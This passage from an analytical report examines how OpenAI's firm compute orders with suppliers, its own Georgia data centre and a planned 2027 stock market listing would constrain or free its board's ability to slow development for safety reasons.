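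There is little sign that suppliers resisted the February reduction, or that OpenAI asked any of them to accept less. Oracle's and Microsoft's backlogs had both grown by midyear. Large new orders could have hidden some cancellations, but OpenAI more likely cut planned capacity that it had not yet ordered.

OpenAI's retreats near Abilene, in Britain and in Norway fit this explanation, because all three seem to have been plans and not firm orders.

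OpenAI's firm orders with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras total about $730 billion, more than the whole February plan, although some of those payments fall due after 2030. If $500 billion falls due by then, OpenAI could cut its $856 billion plan by at most $356 billion before it had to renegotiate a contract.

It would then have to ask each supplier separately. A supplier can in effect veto any reduction in its own contract, and CoreWeave may also need a bank's consent. Suppliers have good reason to refuse because they have borrowed to build the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes the same arrangement at Anthropic, whose promises to pay allow other companies to finance its data centres.

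Suppliers would be most willing to release OpenAI from its contracts when chips are scarce. Directors who wanted to slow down for safety reasons during a boom might therefore find the negotiations easier than they expected. But the chips would probably go to another AI developer, which could use them to train more models, so the board might gain little for its mission.

Suppliers would be much less willing in a slump, and politicians have already raised concerns about the possible consequences for the wider economy. Senator Warren's office (2026) described OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of commitments as running through "complex and often circular partnerships" with companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave. In her letter to OpenAI, Warren worried that the company was preparing to seek government guarantees. In November 2025, Altman had rejected the idea of a bailout, saying "we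 should fail" if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix.

OpenAI is also starting to build its own data centres. In July 2026 it announced a $20 billion project in Effingham County, Georgia, the first it will design and develop on its own. It has a contract with Georgia Power for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, to be delivered between 2028 and 2032, and paid a "considerable" fee to reserve it, according to 史. The project will make OpenAI less dependent on cloud companies, but OpenAI will have fewer ways to share the cost if its directors later decide they want less compute.

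Of the three decisions, this one most clearly supports the view that having many suppliers binds the board. The assumption that no supplier has a veto is wrong for firm orders, and the assumption that suppliers could survive without OpenAI is doubtful for Cerebras and perhaps for Oracle. The directors can still stop signing new contracts, which is a valuable freedom while OpenAI plans to order much more.

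### How a stock market listing would change the tests

When OpenAI submitted its confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, it had not decided when to list, and thought some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). It has since moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 1 December 2026). It is also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

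A public prospectus would probably fill many of the gaps in the comparison of suppliers, as Anthropic's did. It should also disclose business dealings between OpenAI and companies in which Altman has a large personal stake. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected closer scrutiny of his investments. Those investments matter to a board that has to judge whether its chief executive is ordering too much compute or ordering from the wrong company.

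A stock market listing could remove some hidden vetoes. Preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares when a company lists, which ends most of their special voting rights. Amazon or SoftBank might lose a veto that way, if either has one. A separate commercial contract could still contain a consent right.

After a listing, OpenAI would have to announce the dismissal of its chief executive within four business days, and its share price would immediately show investors' reaction. Once any initial restrictions ended, employees could sell their shares on the market instead of depending on a private sale like the one that Altman's dismissal put at risk in 2023. But a fall in the share price would shrink their savings, so they might be just as angry with the directors.

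A safety delay could lead to a lawsuit if shareholders thought OpenAI had misled them about a release. OpenAI could protect itself by warning them in advance. Anthropic warned in its November filing that its models "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, Rijo reported. Investors who buy shares after such a warning will find it harder to complain about the extra safety measures that follow.

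Money from new shareholders would make OpenAI less reliant on its suppliers for investment and guarantees, and so better able to keep paying during a delay. OpenAI would still be bound by its existing orders. The board might even find it harder to reduce one, because OpenAI would probably have to disclose a large reduction, and the supplier's investors and lenders would learn of it at the same time.
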